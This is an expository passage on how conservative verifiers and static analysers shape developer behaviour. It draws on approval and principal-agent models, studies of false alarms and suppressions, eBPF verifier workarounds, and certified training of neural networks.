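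After a few runs, the developer starts to learn which networks the verifier accepts. Someone who submitted the small network a − b from the previous section to an interval verifier would see it fail, and might then discover that the rewritten version passes.

Suppose a developer can try several variants of a design for free, and each has an independent chance of passing. Let A = 0.65, B = 0.1 and V = 10, as in the case where the unsafe design was the better choice for a developer with only one try.

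| Variants tried | Chance that a safe one passes | Chance that an unsafe one passes | Benefit of building safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | 10% | 2.5 |
| 5 | 88% | 41% | 4.7 |
| 20 | Over 99.9% | 88% | 1.2 |

If the safe design costs 3 more, the developer builds safely when allowed five tries at passing the verifier, but not when allowed one or twenty. A few extra tries mainly help safe systems get past false alarms, but many tries let unsafe systems through as well. Variants of one design usually have a lot in common, so the real chances of passing would probably change more slowly with extra tries than they do here.

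A sound verifier never accepts a system that violates the stated property, so the unsafe column would stay at zero however many variants the developer tried. Regulators could therefore give developers unlimited access to it, which they can't safely do with a check that is merely cautious.

### Over-compliance

Real developers also choose how large a safety margin to build in. Economists have found that uncertainty about a legal standard can make people either too careless or too careful.

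Calfee and Craswell (1985), in *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards*, consider people who don't know exactly where a court will draw the line. One of their examples is a railway whose sparks may set fire to neighbouring fields. Let x be the level of risk the railway chooses, L(x) the expected damage, and F(x) the probability that a court holds it liable for all the damage. At the socially best level of risk, x\*, a slight increase in x changes the railway's expected profit at the rate

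[1 − F(x\*)]L′(x\*) − F′(x\*)L(x\*).

The first term is the part of the extra damage that the railway expects not to pay for, which encourages carelessness. The second reflects the greater chance of having to pay at all, which encourages caution. If the second term is larger, the railway takes more care than is worthwhile. This can happen even if courts are as likely to be too lenient as too strict.

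The second effect should be strong in approval decisions, because a developer who narrowly fails loses all of V. Calfee and Craswell show that if violators instead pay only for the damage beyond the legal limit, a slight violation costs almost nothing and uncertainty leads only to under-compliance.

A developer's response also depends on how closely the verdict follows the safety margin. Suppose approval is worth 10 and the ideal spending on safety is 2.

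| Spending on safety | Predictable check: chance of approval | Expected profit | Erratic check: chance of approval | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 0.5 | 35% | 3.5 |
| 2 | 50% | 3 | 50% | 3 |
| 4 | 90% | 5 | 65% | 2.5 |

Under the predictable check, the developer spends twice the ideal amount, because extra spending greatly improves the chance of approval. Under the erratic one, its best choice is to spend nothing and hope for approval. Both checks reject half of the systems with the ideal margin, so their false-alarm rate for those systems doesn't determine how the developer responds. Lando reports the same pattern in Craswell and Calfee's 1986 article and in work by the legal economist Steven Shavell, who thought measurement errors were unlikely to cause under-compliance.

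A conservative verifier could make systems safer than its stated property requires. Developers have a reason to do whatever makes a proof easier, and that might mean adding a larger safety margin. But it might also mean just writing the same system differently, which doesn't make it safer. In the legal model, by contrast, extra caution reduces actual harm.

Predictability is also valuable in itself. Baker and Raskolnikov, in *Harmful Harmless and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law*, observe that large companies will accept less favourable rules if the rules are clear. Some developers may likewise prefer a strict verifier they can run in advance to a more lenient reviewer whose decisions they can't predict.

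### Who applies and who stays out

An approval rule also affects which products companies submit to the regulator. Statisticians study this with principal-agent models. The principal, here a regulator, sets the rules, and the agent, here a company, knows more about its product than the regulator does and responds in its own interest.

*Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing* (Bates, Jordan and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with drug companies that know whether their drugs work. A clinical trial costs $10 million. An effective drug passes 80% of the time, and an ineffective one passes 5% of the time by luck. If approval brings $100 million, the maker of an ineffective drug expects $5 million from a $10 million trial, so it doesn't run one. If approval brings $1 billion, the same company expects $50 million and runs the trial. With 20 ineffective drugs for every effective one, 56% of approved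 drugs would then be ineffective. Cutting the chance of a lucky pass to 0.5% would again deter the makers of ineffective drugs.

In this example a stricter test improves the market, but it may also reject more effective drugs. An effective drug with an 80% chance of passing is worth testing if approval brings more than $12.5 million. If the stricter test halved that chance, approval would have to bring more than $25 million. Effective drugs with small markets would disappear first.

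Shi, Bates and Wainwright (2024), in *Sharp Results for Hypothesis Testing with Risk-Sensitive Agents*, show that when a company is unsure whether its product works, its decision to apply also reveals an upper limit on the probability it assigns to the product being ineffective. With the trial above and a reward of $20 million, for example, a risk-neutral company applies only if it puts that probability at 40% or less.

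*Strategic Hypothesis Testing* (Hossain, Chen and Chen, 2025) counts an effective product as an error if the regulator rejects it or if its maker never applies. In the paper's model, the regulator sets a threshold α, the chance that a product exactly as good as existing ones will pass. Each company then decides whether to apply and how many patients to test. The maker of a product that only matches existing ones gains nothing from a larger trial, so it applies if α times the revenue from approval exceeds the cost of the smallest permitted trial, including fixed development costs. The critical threshold is this total cost divided by the revenue.

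Below the critical threshold, makers of inferior products already stay out. Tightening the test further can't reduce misses, because there are none left, and it may reject more good products or discourage their makers from applying. The best threshold is therefore never below the critical one. It may be higher if the regulator is willing to accept some bad products to get more good ones.

Hossain and colleagues applied the model to public data on three kinds of drugs. They estimated median fixed development costs of about $648 million for cancer drugs, $141 million for heart drugs and $886 million for vaccines. For drugs with roughly the median revenue in each group, the critical threshold was close to 0.05, the threshold the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) commonly uses. For a cancer drug with a revenue of about $5 billion, it was between 0.1 and 0.2. By this estimate, the FDA could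 relax its test for such drugs without attracting ineffective ones, and the current test may discourage companies from developing effective drugs that earn less.

The match at 0.05 is only weak evidence for the model. The cost and revenue figures are rough, and companies may already choose their prices and trial sizes to suit the FDA's rule. The model also has a single test, whereas the FDA typically asks for two successful trials, and an ineffective drug would pass both far less than 5% of the time. A looser threshold for everyone could also attract ineffective drugs with much higher expected revenues. Hossain and colleagues reply that such a drug would rarely become a blockbuster, because doctors and regulators would discover that it doesn't work, but patients might take it for years before that happened.

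The model also shows how a regulator could be misled by the share of good applicants it rejects. If the test becomes easier, companies whose products are only slightly better than existing ones start to apply, and many of them fail. That share can then rise even as more good products reach the market. Similarly, a verifier's false-alarm rate among submitted systems could fall only because developers with hard-to-verify systems have stopped submitting them.

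Wrongful rejection may hurt smaller firms more. In *Regulatory Errors with Endogenous Agendas*, Carpenter and Ting predict that wrongful rejections will fall mainly on small firms when the period of experimentation before submission is short, and mainly on large firms when it is long.

Drug trials deter bad applicants partly because they are expensive, while running a software verifier often costs very little. A sound verifier doesn't need this deterrent, but a merely cautious check might need a fee in its place. In the approval model with V = 10 and B = 0.1, any fee above 1 makes an unsafe submission unprofitable. If the check rejects half of all safe systems, a safe developer expects a profit of 2 before the fee, so a fee slightly above 1 still leaves a profit. If it rejects 65% of them, the expected profit before the fee is only 0.5, and the same fee deters the safe developer too.

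## Ignoring, suppressing and switching off warnings

Most static analysers' warnings are only advisory, so a programmer who thinks a warning is wrong can ignore it, suppress it so that it doesn't come back, or switch off the check that produced it. The best-known studies of this behaviour date from 2009 to 2019, before AI models could help sort real warnings from spurious ones. They mostly concern bug finders, so their results may not carry over exactly to sound verifiers, where the problem is probably worse because these tools have to report everything they can't prove safe.

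### What developers say about false alarms

For *Why Don’t Software Developers Use Static Analysis Tools to Find Bugs?* (2013), Johnson, Song and colleagues interviewed 16 professional developers and four graduate students with industry experience. All 20 thought static analysers were useful. But 14 complained about the output, including false alarms and too many warnings, and 19 said the tools didn't explain problems well enough. The interviews didn't cover people who had never tried such a tool.

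For *What Developers Want and Need from Program Analysis*, Christakis and Bird (2016) invited 2,000 randomly chosen Microsoft developers to take a survey, and 375 responded. One question was what share of warnings could be false before the developer would find a tool unacceptable.

| Share of warnings that are false | Developers who would accept it |
|---|---|
| 5% | 90% |
| 15% | 47% |
| 20% | 24% |

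Very few of these developers would tolerate the verifier in the earlier example of 1,000 systems, where 79% of rejections were false alarms.

Only 9%, though, said they had used program analysis and then stopped. The most common reason, which 24% of this group gave, was that their team no longer required it. Another 21% couldn't find a suitable tool, and 18% had moved to a team or company that didn't use one. These figures wouldn't include someone who keeps running a tool but ignores its output. The respondents split almost evenly on which error is worse, with 49.3% wanting fewer false alarms even if the tool missed some real issues, and 50.7% wanting the opposite.

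The developers' biggest complaint was that tools came with the wrong checks switched on, such as variable-naming rules their team didn't follow. A more precise analysis wouldn't remove these warnings.

False alarms are still a common complaint. Wadhams, Izurieta and Reinhold (2024), in *Barriers to Using Static Application Security Testing (SAST) Tools*, reviewed 89 papers on tools that search code for security flaws. More than two thirds of the papers mentioned false alarms as a problem, nearly twice as many as mentioned poor output, the next most common problem. This count measures how often researchers write about false alarms, so it is only a rough guide to how many developers are put off by them. *An Empirical Analysis of CodeQL False Positives and Query Refinements* (2026) also lists false alarms as a key reason developers distrust or avoid these tools.

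### How false alarms hide real bugs

Every false alarm takes time to inspect and makes people less likely to believe the next warning. Suppose that inspecting a warning takes 30 minutes, and that catching a real bug early saves three hours. Inspection is then worthwhile if at least one warning in six is real. In the example of 1,000 systems, the rejections are worth inspecting at first, when 21% of them are correct, but not once safer systems have reduced that share to 5%.

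Developers have to learn from experience how reliable a tool is. A simple rule is to estimate the share of real warnings as

(real warnings seen + 1) / (all warnings seen + 2).

This estimate starts at one half and falls to one in seven after five false alarms in a row, at which point the developer stops inspecting warnings. If 30% of the tool's warnings are real, each inspection takes 30 minutes and saves 54 on average, so the tool is worth using. But about 17% of developers will see five false alarms at the start and give up on it. They will then ignore the real warnings too, so they will never learn that the tool was worth using.

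Bessey, Block and colleagues (2010), who made the commercial bug finder Coverity, report in *A Few Billion Lines of Code Later* that people tend to dismiss the tool if roughly the first three reports are false. They found that false-alarm rates above 30% easily cause problems, and they aimed for less than 20%. These numbers come from sales visits and customer support, not from a controlled study.

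Guo and Engler measured the effect more directly by following 2,125 Coverity reports about the Linux kernel from 2006 and 2007 and recording which ones developers examined and classified. The table shows how this depended on what had happened to reports in the same file after the previous scan.

| Earlier reports in the same file | Later reports that developers examined |
|---|---|
| Nobody examined them | 50% |
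| Developers marked them as false alarms | 56% |
| Developers confirmed them as real bugs | 67% |
| Developers fixed them | 80% |

False alarms seem to have discouraged developers, but developers may also have cared most about the files with confirmed bugs. The two checks with the highest false-alarm rates provide better evidence. Developers examined 72% of the reports from these checks in the first scan and a much smaller share in later scans.

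Distrust also affects how developers judge the warnings they do read. Bessey and colleagues found that users often label a report as false because they don't understand it, and that each such mistake makes the next one easier. One programmer dismissed correct warnings by insisting that the C standard allows a program to write one position past the end of an array. Coverity's makers gave up on some analyses because users would have found the reports too hard to follow. For many years these included checks for errors in how parallel parts of a program interact, even though such errors weren't especially hard to find.

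False alarms can help show where real bugs are. Guo and Engler found that directories with more false alarms tended to have more bugs reported by users, with a correlation of 0.42. They suggest that convoluted code leads both analysers and programmers to make mistakes.

Developers can miss more bugs with a sound analyser than with an unsound one if the sound analyser raises more false alarms and they pay much less attention to its warnings as a result.

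| | Sound analyser | Bug finder |
|---|---|---|
| Real bugs reported | 10 | 7 |
| False alarms | 90 | 3 |
| Share of warnings that developers inspect | 30% | 90% |
| Real bugs that developers see, on average | 3 | 6.3 |

The sound analyser still has an advantage if developers deal with every warning, because they will then have proved that the program satisfies the property. Even one open warning leaves that proof incomplete.

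### Effective false positives at Google and Facebook

Google judges its analysers by what developers do with the warnings. *Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google* (Sadowski et al., 2018) defines an "effective false positive" as a warning that a developer sees but takes no positive action on. This includes correct warnings that the developer doesn't understand, but not incorrect warnings that prompt someone to make the code more readable.

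Google arrived at this approach after three failed attempts to get its engineers to use FindBugs, a tool that finds bugs in Java programs. In 2006 it ran the tool every night and listed the results on a dashboard, which few engineers visited. In 2009 hundreds of engineers spent a week reviewing 3,954 warnings. They filed bug reports for 44% of the warnings but fixed only 16%, which suggests that many of the bugs were real but not worth fixing. Google then posted the warnings as comments during code review, in which colleagues approve each change to a program. It dropped this system in 2011, partly because effective false positives had made engineers lose confidence in the tool.

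By 2018 Google allowed no effective false positives from checks that could stop a program from compiling, and up to 10% from checks that ran during code review. Engineers could click "Please fix" or "Not useful" on each result. If the ratio of "Not useful" to "Please fix" clicks went above 10%, the team in charge switched the analyser off until its authors had improved it.

About once a week, someone complained that one check was wrong, though it was right every time. The team rewrote the check's message to explain the rule more clearly, and the complaints stopped. Clearer messages can therefore reduce an analyser's effective false positives without making it more accurate.

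At Facebook, the timing of warnings strongly affected whether programmers acted on them. The company's engineers first ran their analyser, Infer, every night on the entire code of its Android app, then picked out 20 to 30 issues and assigned them to the programmers who seemed best placed to fix them. Almost nobody acted on these issues, although the team believed fewer than 20% were false. The engineers then ran Infer on each proposed change and posted the results during code review. Programmers now fixed more than 70% of the issues, even though the analysis and its false-alarm rate were the same.

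Facebook's programmers explained that a warning during review concerns code they are already thinking about, while a warning from a nightly run makes them drop what they are doing and often concerns code someone else wrote. The comparison wasn't a controlled experiment, since new code is also easier to change than code that has worked for years. But the difference is so large that timing probably matters at least as much as a modest change in the false-alarm rate. Warnings shown during review take less effort to inspect, so they are worth inspecting even if a smaller share of them are real.

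### Suppressions and baselines

Developers who don't want to abandon a tool can silence some of its warnings. A suppression is an instruction to ignore a particular warning or piece of code, usually written as a comment next to the code. A baseline is a record of all existing warnings, which the tool then hides so that developers see only new ones. In Christakis and Bird's survey, 46% of developers used some way of suppressing warnings.

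Baselines are common in large, old programs. Bessey and colleagues observed that companies tend to fix everything if the tool finds fewer than about 1,000 bugs, and otherwise fix only new ones. They consider this more rational than it seems, because changing code that nobody has touched for years may break it, but the real bugs in the baseline stay in the program. Some managers also came to dislike improvements to the tool because better versions reported more errors, and some companies avoided this by never upgrading. One company had fixed about 1,200 of 2,400 reported errors when it upgraded to a version that reported 3,600. Its manager was furious because the upgrade seemed to have undone the team's work.

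*An Empirical Study of Suppressed Static Analysis Warnings* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) counted 7,357 suppression comments in 46 open-source Python projects that used the checker Pylint, or about one for every 900 lines of code. Fourteen projects had none, and one had 3,200. Over a third of the comments concerned conventions such as naming, while about 10% concerned possible bugs and runtime errors.

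Hu and colleagues studied ten of the projects and found that 952 of 1,873 suppressions (50.8%) no longer suppressed anything. For example, a developer might rename a badly named class but forget to delete the comment that allowed the old name. A leftover comment can hide a warning about code that someone adds later. Of the 1,537 suppressions whose history the team traced, only 59 (about 4%) came to hide more warnings than before, at least 184 in total, though the method undercounts such cases.

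In principle, anyone can review a suppression comment, since it is easy to find and usually names the warning it hides, but developers often don't record why they added it. Hu and colleagues read the code changes and any related discussion for 113 suppressions, and sometimes reproduced the warnings, but could identify a specific reason for only 77. Formal deviations in regulated industries, by contrast, require a written justification and someone's approval.

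Researchers disagree about how often developers suppress warnings because they are false alarms. Hu and colleagues list false alarms among the common reasons, along with misleading messages and poorly configured tools. Liargkovas and Panourgia (2023), in *Quieting the Static*, examined 1,425 Java projects and found that false alarms caused only a small share of suppressions. Many of the others left poor code in place for someone to fix later. The two teams studied different languages and tools, and it is hard to tell from old code why its author suppressed a warning. Either way, the number of suppressions in a project is a poor measure of how often its checker is wrong.

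Better tools could make suppressions easier to manage. Joelsson (2025), in *RFR*, quotes a proposal by the developer Archie Cobbs to make the Java compiler warn about suppressions that have no effect. Some developers interviewed by Johnson and colleagues wanted to suppress warnings temporarily. One was afraid of forgetting to turn a warning back on. Another wanted to record, for example, that a warning doesn't matter now but would under certain conditions.

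### Rust's "unsafe" blocks

The programming language Rust has built-in exceptions to its safety checks. Its compiler rejects any ordinary code that it can't show to be free of certain memory errors. For example, it doesn't let two parts of a program hold permission to change the same data at the same time.

This rule causes false alarms. For example, a program can safely change both halves of a list at once because they don't overlap, but the compiler treats each half as part of the same list and rejects the program. Rust's standard library therefore includes a function that splits the list inside a block marked "unsafe", where programmers can use a few extra operations that the compiler can't verify, such as reading from a memory address that the program has calculated. The function first checks that the split point lies within the list. Other programmers can then call it without writing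 unsafe code.

An unsafe block is narrower than a typical suppression, because the compiler's usual checks still apply inside it. It is also easier to review, because the extra operations it allows are illegal anywhere else and a reviewer can find them all by searching for "unsafe". A single setting can ban unsafe blocks from a project's own code, but not from the libraries it uses.

Reviewing only the unsafe blocks isn't always enough, because a block might rely on a length that ordinary code calculates elsewhere. If that calculation is wrong, the program can corrupt memory. The compiler's guarantee therefore depends on people having correctly checked both the unsafe blocks and the code they rely on.

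### Where developers tolerate false alarms

Some developers will put up with far more false alarms than the Microsoft survey suggests. For *False negative* (2023), Ami, Moran and colleagues interviewed 20 practitioners about tools that look for security flaws. Nearly all worried more about missed flaws than about false alarms, and some would accept a tool even if 80% or more of its warnings were false. An engineer who worked on car sensors said a bug could kill people or cost millions, so ten false alarms didn't matter by comparison.

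The interviewees' patience with false alarms depended on whether the tool also found real problems. A developer of a Java web server was willing to read through 100 false alarms if some of the warnings were likely to be real, but had dropped tools that produced only false alarms. Web servers have to handle suspicious-looking requests, and the tools wrongly reported this as a flaw. Another interviewee had told a former employer that a tool with 80% false alarms was a waste of time.

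The interviewees came from a survey about security tools and from the researchers' professional networks, so they may care more about security than most developers do. Their choice of tools didn't always match their stated priorities. Only one interviewee described thoroughly testing several tools before choosing, while others relied on reputation, cost or ease of use.

*Why do or why don't software developers use static analysis tools?* (Umann and Porkoláb, 2025) describes a 2024 survey with 175 responses from users of security tools. 54% of users hadn't changed their tool's settings. Those who had were more likely to switch checks on than off, perhaps partly because the default settings already leave out the noisiest checks. In *Rising Tolerance For Static Analysis False Positives?*, O'Callahan (2017) had already noticed developers working through large numbers of false alarms in case a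 few warnings were real. O'Callahan wasn't sure why, but guessed that people had come to value finding the subtle bugs that such tools can catch.

The cost of missing a flaw explains much of the difference. If a missed flaw costs $1 million and inspecting a warning costs $100, inspection breaks even when only one warning in 10,000 is real. Few warnings about naming conventions could justify a $100 inspection.

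Who bears the consequences of a bug also matters. When Bessey and colleagues showed potential customers a serious bug, some shrugged and said that the program would crash and they would get a call. One of Ami and colleagues' interviewees, by contrast, worked on software for a government client that required security certification. If the security team found a flaw the day before a release, the company had to postpone it.

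Christakis and Bird asked developers whether they would rather deal with false alarms when these were easy to recognise or when the code was critical, and 55% chose the ones that were easy to recognise. For many developers, making warnings quicker to check may therefore increase tolerance of false alarms more than reminding them how much is at stake.

Practitioners who fear missed flaws are also wary of letting developers decide which warnings to act on, as Google's measure does. One told Ami and colleagues that people may dismiss a new warning just because it resembles an old false alarm. The engineer who worked on car sensors said managers had once let a small fix skip the company's two analysers. The fix contained a flaw that static analysis could have caught, and the flaw cost the company millions.

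## Rewriting safe programs until the verifier accepts them

Developers can't suppress a rejection if the verifier decides whether their program runs. The Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, contains such a verifier. It checks eBPF extensions, which are programs that developers load into a running kernel to filter network traffic, watch for attacks or measure performance. A bug inside the kernel can crash the whole machine, not just one application as is usually the case, so the kernel loads only extensions that the verifier can prove safe.

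If the eBPF verifier rejects a safe extension, the developer can stop using eBPF or look for a workaround, which is a change made only to get the program accepted.

### What the eBPF verifier checks

Developers usually write extensions in C or Rust. A compiler translates the code into bytecode, a list of simple instructions, and the verifier examines only the bytecode. *Rex* (Jia, Qin and colleagues, 2025) divides the verifier's checks into five groups. In the table, a "pointer" is a value that holds a memory address.

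| Property | What the extension must do | How the verifier checks it |
|---|---|---|
| Memory safety | Use only memory it has permission to use | Tracks which values are pointers and how much memory each one covers |
| Type safety | Treat each piece of data as what it is | Compares the position and size of every access with the object stored there |
| Resource safety | Release every lock or object it acquires | Looks for the release on every path, and allows only one lock at a time |
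| Termination | Finish | Looks for backward jumps and limits how many instructions it will examine |
| Stack safety | Fit into a small working memory | Adds up the memory that nested function calls use |

The verifier simulates every instruction on every path and records the contents of each register, one of the few slots for values that the program is working on. For example, according to the Linux kernel documentation's *eBPF verifier* page, copying a pointer to another register produces a second pointer, but adding two pointers produces an ordinary number, which the program may not use as an address.

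The verifier relies partly on ranges to track numbers. *bpf: Introduce proof-based verifier enhancement* (Sun, 2025) attributes some rejections of safe programs to the imprecision described earlier.

The verifier also has to finish quickly, so it rejects any program that would require it to examine more than 1 million instructions. An instruction counts once for each path on which the verifier examines it, according to eBPF Docs. Ten two-way splits create up to 1,024 paths, so 1,000 instructions after them could count as 1,024,000 and exceed the limit. The verifier can often skip a path if its earlier work already covers the values on it, but a small difference in one register may prevent this. The Linux kernel documentation's *BPF Design Q&A* lists further limits, including 512 bytes of stack memory and a maximum number of successive branches. It says developers can find out whether the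 verifier will accept a program only by trying to load it.

Many developers repeatedly rewrote safe programs until the verifier accepted them. Before 2019, an extension could have at most 4,096 instructions, and the verifier rejected it if checking it meant examining more than about 131,000. Starovoitov (2019), in *bpf: increase complexity limit and maximum program size*, describes users who wrote scripts that lowered a constant in the program, recompiled it and tried to load it again, until they found the largest amount of work the verifier would accept. Others split one program into a chain of up to 32. Adding instructions or debugging messages sometimes made the verifier accept a program, and removing code sometimes made it reject one.

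A faster verifier allowed Starovoitov to raise both limits to 1 million. Less than two months later, Starovoitov raised the limit on sequences of jumps from 1,024 to 8,192 because it too was causing the verifier to reject valid programs.

This trial and error wastes time, but it doesn't game the verifier, because repeated attempts can't get an unsafe program past a sound verifier. The eBPF verifier is nearly sound, but Gbadamosi, Leonardi and colleagues (2024) warn in *The eBPF Runtime in the Linux Kernel* that bugs in its code can let unsafe programs through.

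### The language-verifier gap

A safe program can follow all the rules of C and still fail the verifier, because the compiler and the verifier enforce different rules. Jia and colleagues call this mismatch the language-verifier gap. Developers know the rules of their programming language, but the verifier's rules apply to compiler-generated bytecode, which they seldom read.

Jia and colleagues searched the histories of popular eBPF projects to find out what developers do when the verifier rejects a safe program. The projects included Cilium (networking and security for large clusters of machines), Aya (a toolkit for writing extensions in Rust) and Katran (which spreads network traffic across servers). They found 72 commits (recorded changes to the code) that dealt with verifier problems, and confirmed that the original program was safe in every case.

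| Workaround | Count |
|---|---|
| Splitting or simplifying a program to stay within the verifier's limits | 27 |
| Steering the compiler towards bytecode that the verifier accepts | 22 |
| Changing the code to help the verifier's analysis | 15 |
| Avoiding a bug in the verifier | 9 |
| Writing a new version of an existing function | 1 |

The counts add up to 74, presumably because they include two problems reported by the developers of other systems, BMC and Electrode.

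These figures show which workarounds are common but not how often developers need one. The team searched for keywords and kept only commits about verifier problems, so the study doesn't count programs that passed at the first attempt. It also misses workarounds that developers finished before they first committed the code.

In one case from Cilium, the verifier rejected a program because of how the compiler, LLVM, had translated it. The program needed the address at which a network packet begins. The kernel's interface declares the field for this address as a 32-bit number, although it stands for a pointer, so LLVM copied it with a 32-bit instruction. The verifier treats the result of such a copy as an ordinary number, and it rejected the program because a later instruction read from that address. Nothing was wrong with the C code, and the error message referred to a register instead of a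 line in the source file.

Cilium's developers solved the problem by using inline assembly to write the instruction for reading the field by hand, so that the compiler would not change it. The new version does exactly what the old one was meant to do.

In a similar case, a program read a 32-bit number and used only its upper half. The compiler shortened the read to those 16 bits, and the verifier rejected the program because the size of the read no longer matched the field. The developers added a keyword that forbids this optimisation. Yet many extensions pass only if the compiler optimises them at one particular level, because the verifier is designed around the patterns that this level produces.

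The workarounds that help the analysis are closer to the rewritten neural network in the earlier example. In Cilium, two kinds of network policy once shared a block of code to avoid repetition. After the code paths for the two kinds met, the verifier treated a pointer to the policy as an ordinary number. The developers moved the shared code into a function and called it separately on each path. They kept the two branches apart by hand, which the verifier in the division-by-zero example could have done itself.

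Verifier bugs create work even after they are fixed. One bug made the verifier reject a valid memory access in Cilium. Newer kernels had the fix, but Cilium also had to run on kernels without it, so its developers rewrote a correct program to avoid the bug. In Aya, the verifier rejected the standard routines for filling and copying memory, so the developers replaced them with simple loops.

### Seven programs instead of two

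The verifier's limits can shape the design of a whole system. BMC speeds up Memcached, a popular program that keeps frequently used data in memory, by answering many requests inside the kernel. In principle this takes two extensions, one for incoming and one for outgoing traffic, but BMC's developers split them into seven to satisfy the verifier.

The seven programs invoke each other through tail calls, which jump from one extension to another and never return. A program can't pass its intermediate results along with the jump, so it has to store them in a shared table for the next program to read.

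Splitting wasn't enough, because BMC also has to search through the contents of each packet. The code correctly checked at every step that it was still inside the packet, but these checks produced so many jumps that the verifier stopped before finishing its analysis. The developers therefore capped the amount of data BMC could handle. Unlike the inline assembly in Cilium, this workaround made the program less capable.

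Jia and colleagues rewrote BMC for Rex, their alternative to the verifier, which relies on the Rust compiler and runtime checks. The new version has 326 lines and the original has 513. Part of the difference probably comes from using Rust instead of C, but the team points out that the eBPF verifier would reject the shorter code if it were compiled for eBPF.

| Version, on eight processor cores | Requests per second |
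|---|---|
| Memcached alone | 365,000 |
| With the original BMC | 1.92 million |
| With BMC rewritten for Rex | 1.98 million |

The split seems to have reduced speed only slightly, and even the awkward version handles five times as many requests as Memcached alone. In the earlier model's terms, approval was so much better than leaving that it justified a laborious redesign. An extension that made Memcached only 10% faster might not have justified the same effort. The kernel's developers have raised the limits since the original BMC, so a similar project might need fewer pieces today.

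### Unclear error messages

Before developers can redesign a program, they have to work out why the verifier rejected it. Zheng, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Bridging the Diagnostic Gap in eBPF Verifier Rejections*, studied how much the verifier's output helps. They collected 936 problem reports from Stack Overflow, GitHub and the kernel's tests, and tried to reproduce each one on a recent kernel. The verifier rejected the program in 235 cases.

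For 47% of these rejections, the kernel returned only EINVAL, a generic code for an invalid argument. The verifier also prints a message, but the most frequent one, about an invalid memory access, covered 28 rejections with nine different root causes. Cilium's developers received nearly the same message. The message identifies the instruction where the verifier stopped, but the mistake is often much earlier, where the program lost a fact that the proof needed.

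Zheng and colleagues attribute 191 of the 235 rejections (81%) to bugs in the program. In the other 44, the source code was correct, and the developers fixed the compilation in 18 cases, the environment in 14 and the verifier in 12.

The share of the verifier's rejections that are false alarms could differ from 19%. The team counted a case as a program bug if the repair changed the source code. Adding an unnecessary check to satisfy the verifier also changes the source code, so some of the 191 cases counted as program bugs may be false alarms. But the sample also includes the kernel's own tests, some of which contain deliberate mistakes. The 701 reports that the team left out could have a different mix of bugs and false alarms, and many of them concern programs that the newer kernel accepts.

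The team then built a tool, bpfix, that reads the verifier's log and finds where in the program the necessary fact was lost. They tested it by giving three language models 75 broken programs, with either the raw log or the tool's diagnosis.

| Model | Repaired in one attempt, raw log | Repaired in one attempt, with diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6 27B | 22 (29%) | 38 (51%) |
| GLM 5.2 | 28 (37%) | 38 (51%) |
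| Qwen2.5 3B | 0 (0%) | 8 (11%) |

Better localisation raised the success rate by 11 to 21 percentage points. When allowed one retry, Qwen3.6 repaired 30 programs with the raw log and 44 with the diagnosis. None of the three models was among the strongest available in 2026, so a leading model would probably have a success rate well above 37% with the raw log.

With the raw log, 53 of Qwen3.6's 75 attempts passed the verifier, but 31 of those 53 then failed tests of whether the program still did its job. For GLM 5.2, 36 of the 64 programs that passed the verifier failed these tests. This is another example of the specification gap, since the verifier checks that an extension won't harm the kernel, not that it does anything useful. A developer or an AI agent that keeps changing a program until it loads may end up with a safe program that no longer works.

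Linux kernel developers have started to improve the verifier's error messages. Dwivedi (2026) observes in *History log of /linux/kernel/bpf/diagnostics.c* that even experts sometimes have to read the verifier's source code to understand a rejection, and that this delay matters more now that AI tools write eBPF programs. For many common errors, the new reports name the rule that failed, show the relevant line of source code, trace the steps that led to the failure and suggest a fix. Linus Torvalds, who leads the kernel's development, merged the changes in August 2026 for Linux 7.3.

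Clearer messages make redesign easier, though they don't reduce the number of false alarms. In the earlier model, easier redesign strengthens the incentive to build safely. However, Dwivedi postponed the reports about exceeding the verifier's limits, and those limits caused the most common type of workaround in Jia and colleagues' study.

### Who gains and who pays

The people who write extensions bear most of the burden. Solleza, Adam and colleagues (2025), in *Kernel Extension DSLs Should Be Verifier-Safe!*, argue that eBPF makes the kernel safer by shifting work to these developers, who may be experts in networking or scheduling but not in the verifier. They propose small specialised languages whose compilers produce only programs the verifier accepts. Each language's maintainers, rather than its users, would then have to learn the verifier's quirks. Existing specialised languages for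 eBPF, such as BPFTrace, still let users write programs that the verifier rejects.

Workarounds continue to take up developers' time after the program loads. Someone who later tidies up the hand-written instruction in Cilium, or updates the compiler, could cause the verifier to reject the program again without changing what it does. Developers who support several kernel versions have to get their programs past several verifiers, each with its own limits and bugs.

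According to the kernel's documentation, later versions will accept every program that earlier ones accepted. But *In search of a stable BPF verifier* (Alden, 2025) reports that new kernels do break existing programs, and that the kernel's developers try to fix unintended breakage when it happens. BPF developers therefore have to recheck even unchanged programs against each new kernel.

The benefits go to everyone who depends on the machine, including the developers themselves. The program bugs in Zheng and colleagues' study include 22 cases in which a program could read a packet without checking its length on every path, 19 missing checks for null pointers and 15 mishandled releases of a resource. Some of these would never have caused trouble, but others could have crashed a kernel or slowly used up its memory. A developer has to satisfy the eBPF verifier before the extension can run, whereas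 Facebook's programmers could ignore nightly warnings.

Some workarounds also make a program easier to analyse later. A fixed upper limit on a loop, or an explicit length check just before each access, helps human reviewers and other tools as well as the verifier. Other workarounds make a program harder to analyse. Inline assembly is less readable than C, and a reviewer of BMC has to follow data through seven programs and the tables that connect them.

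The overall effect on safety depends partly on developers who gave up on the verifier, and neither study includes them. Jia and colleagues looked at projects that had found a way past the verifier, and every case in Zheng and colleagues' collection comes with the developer's own repair. Some of those who gave up may have moved their code out of the kernel, which is slower but protects the kernel from their mistakes. Others may have written a kernel module, an older type of extension that Linux loads without any proof of safety, so a simple programming error can crash the machine. Large, complex extensions are the most likely to exceed the verifier's limits and also offer the most room for such errors. If false alarms push even a small share of them into modules, some of the extensions most prone to error will run without verification.

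## Training neural networks to be easy to verify

Developers of kernel extensions change their programs by hand until the verifier accepts them, but developers of neural networks can leave much of this work to the training process. Certified training runs a simple verifier on the network throughout training and adjusts the weights to make robustness easier to prove. The resulting network behaves differently from a normally trained one and usually makes more mistakes on ordinary inputs.

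### Turning a bound into a loss

Training lowers a loss, a number that is high when the network does badly. For a classifier with two classes, the usual loss is ln(1 + e^(−m)), where m is the correct class's score minus the other class's score. The loss is 0.05 when m is 3, 0.69 when m is 0, and 3.05 when m is −3. With more classes, the formula has an exponential term for each incorrect class. The computer calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the loss, then adjusts the weights to lower it.

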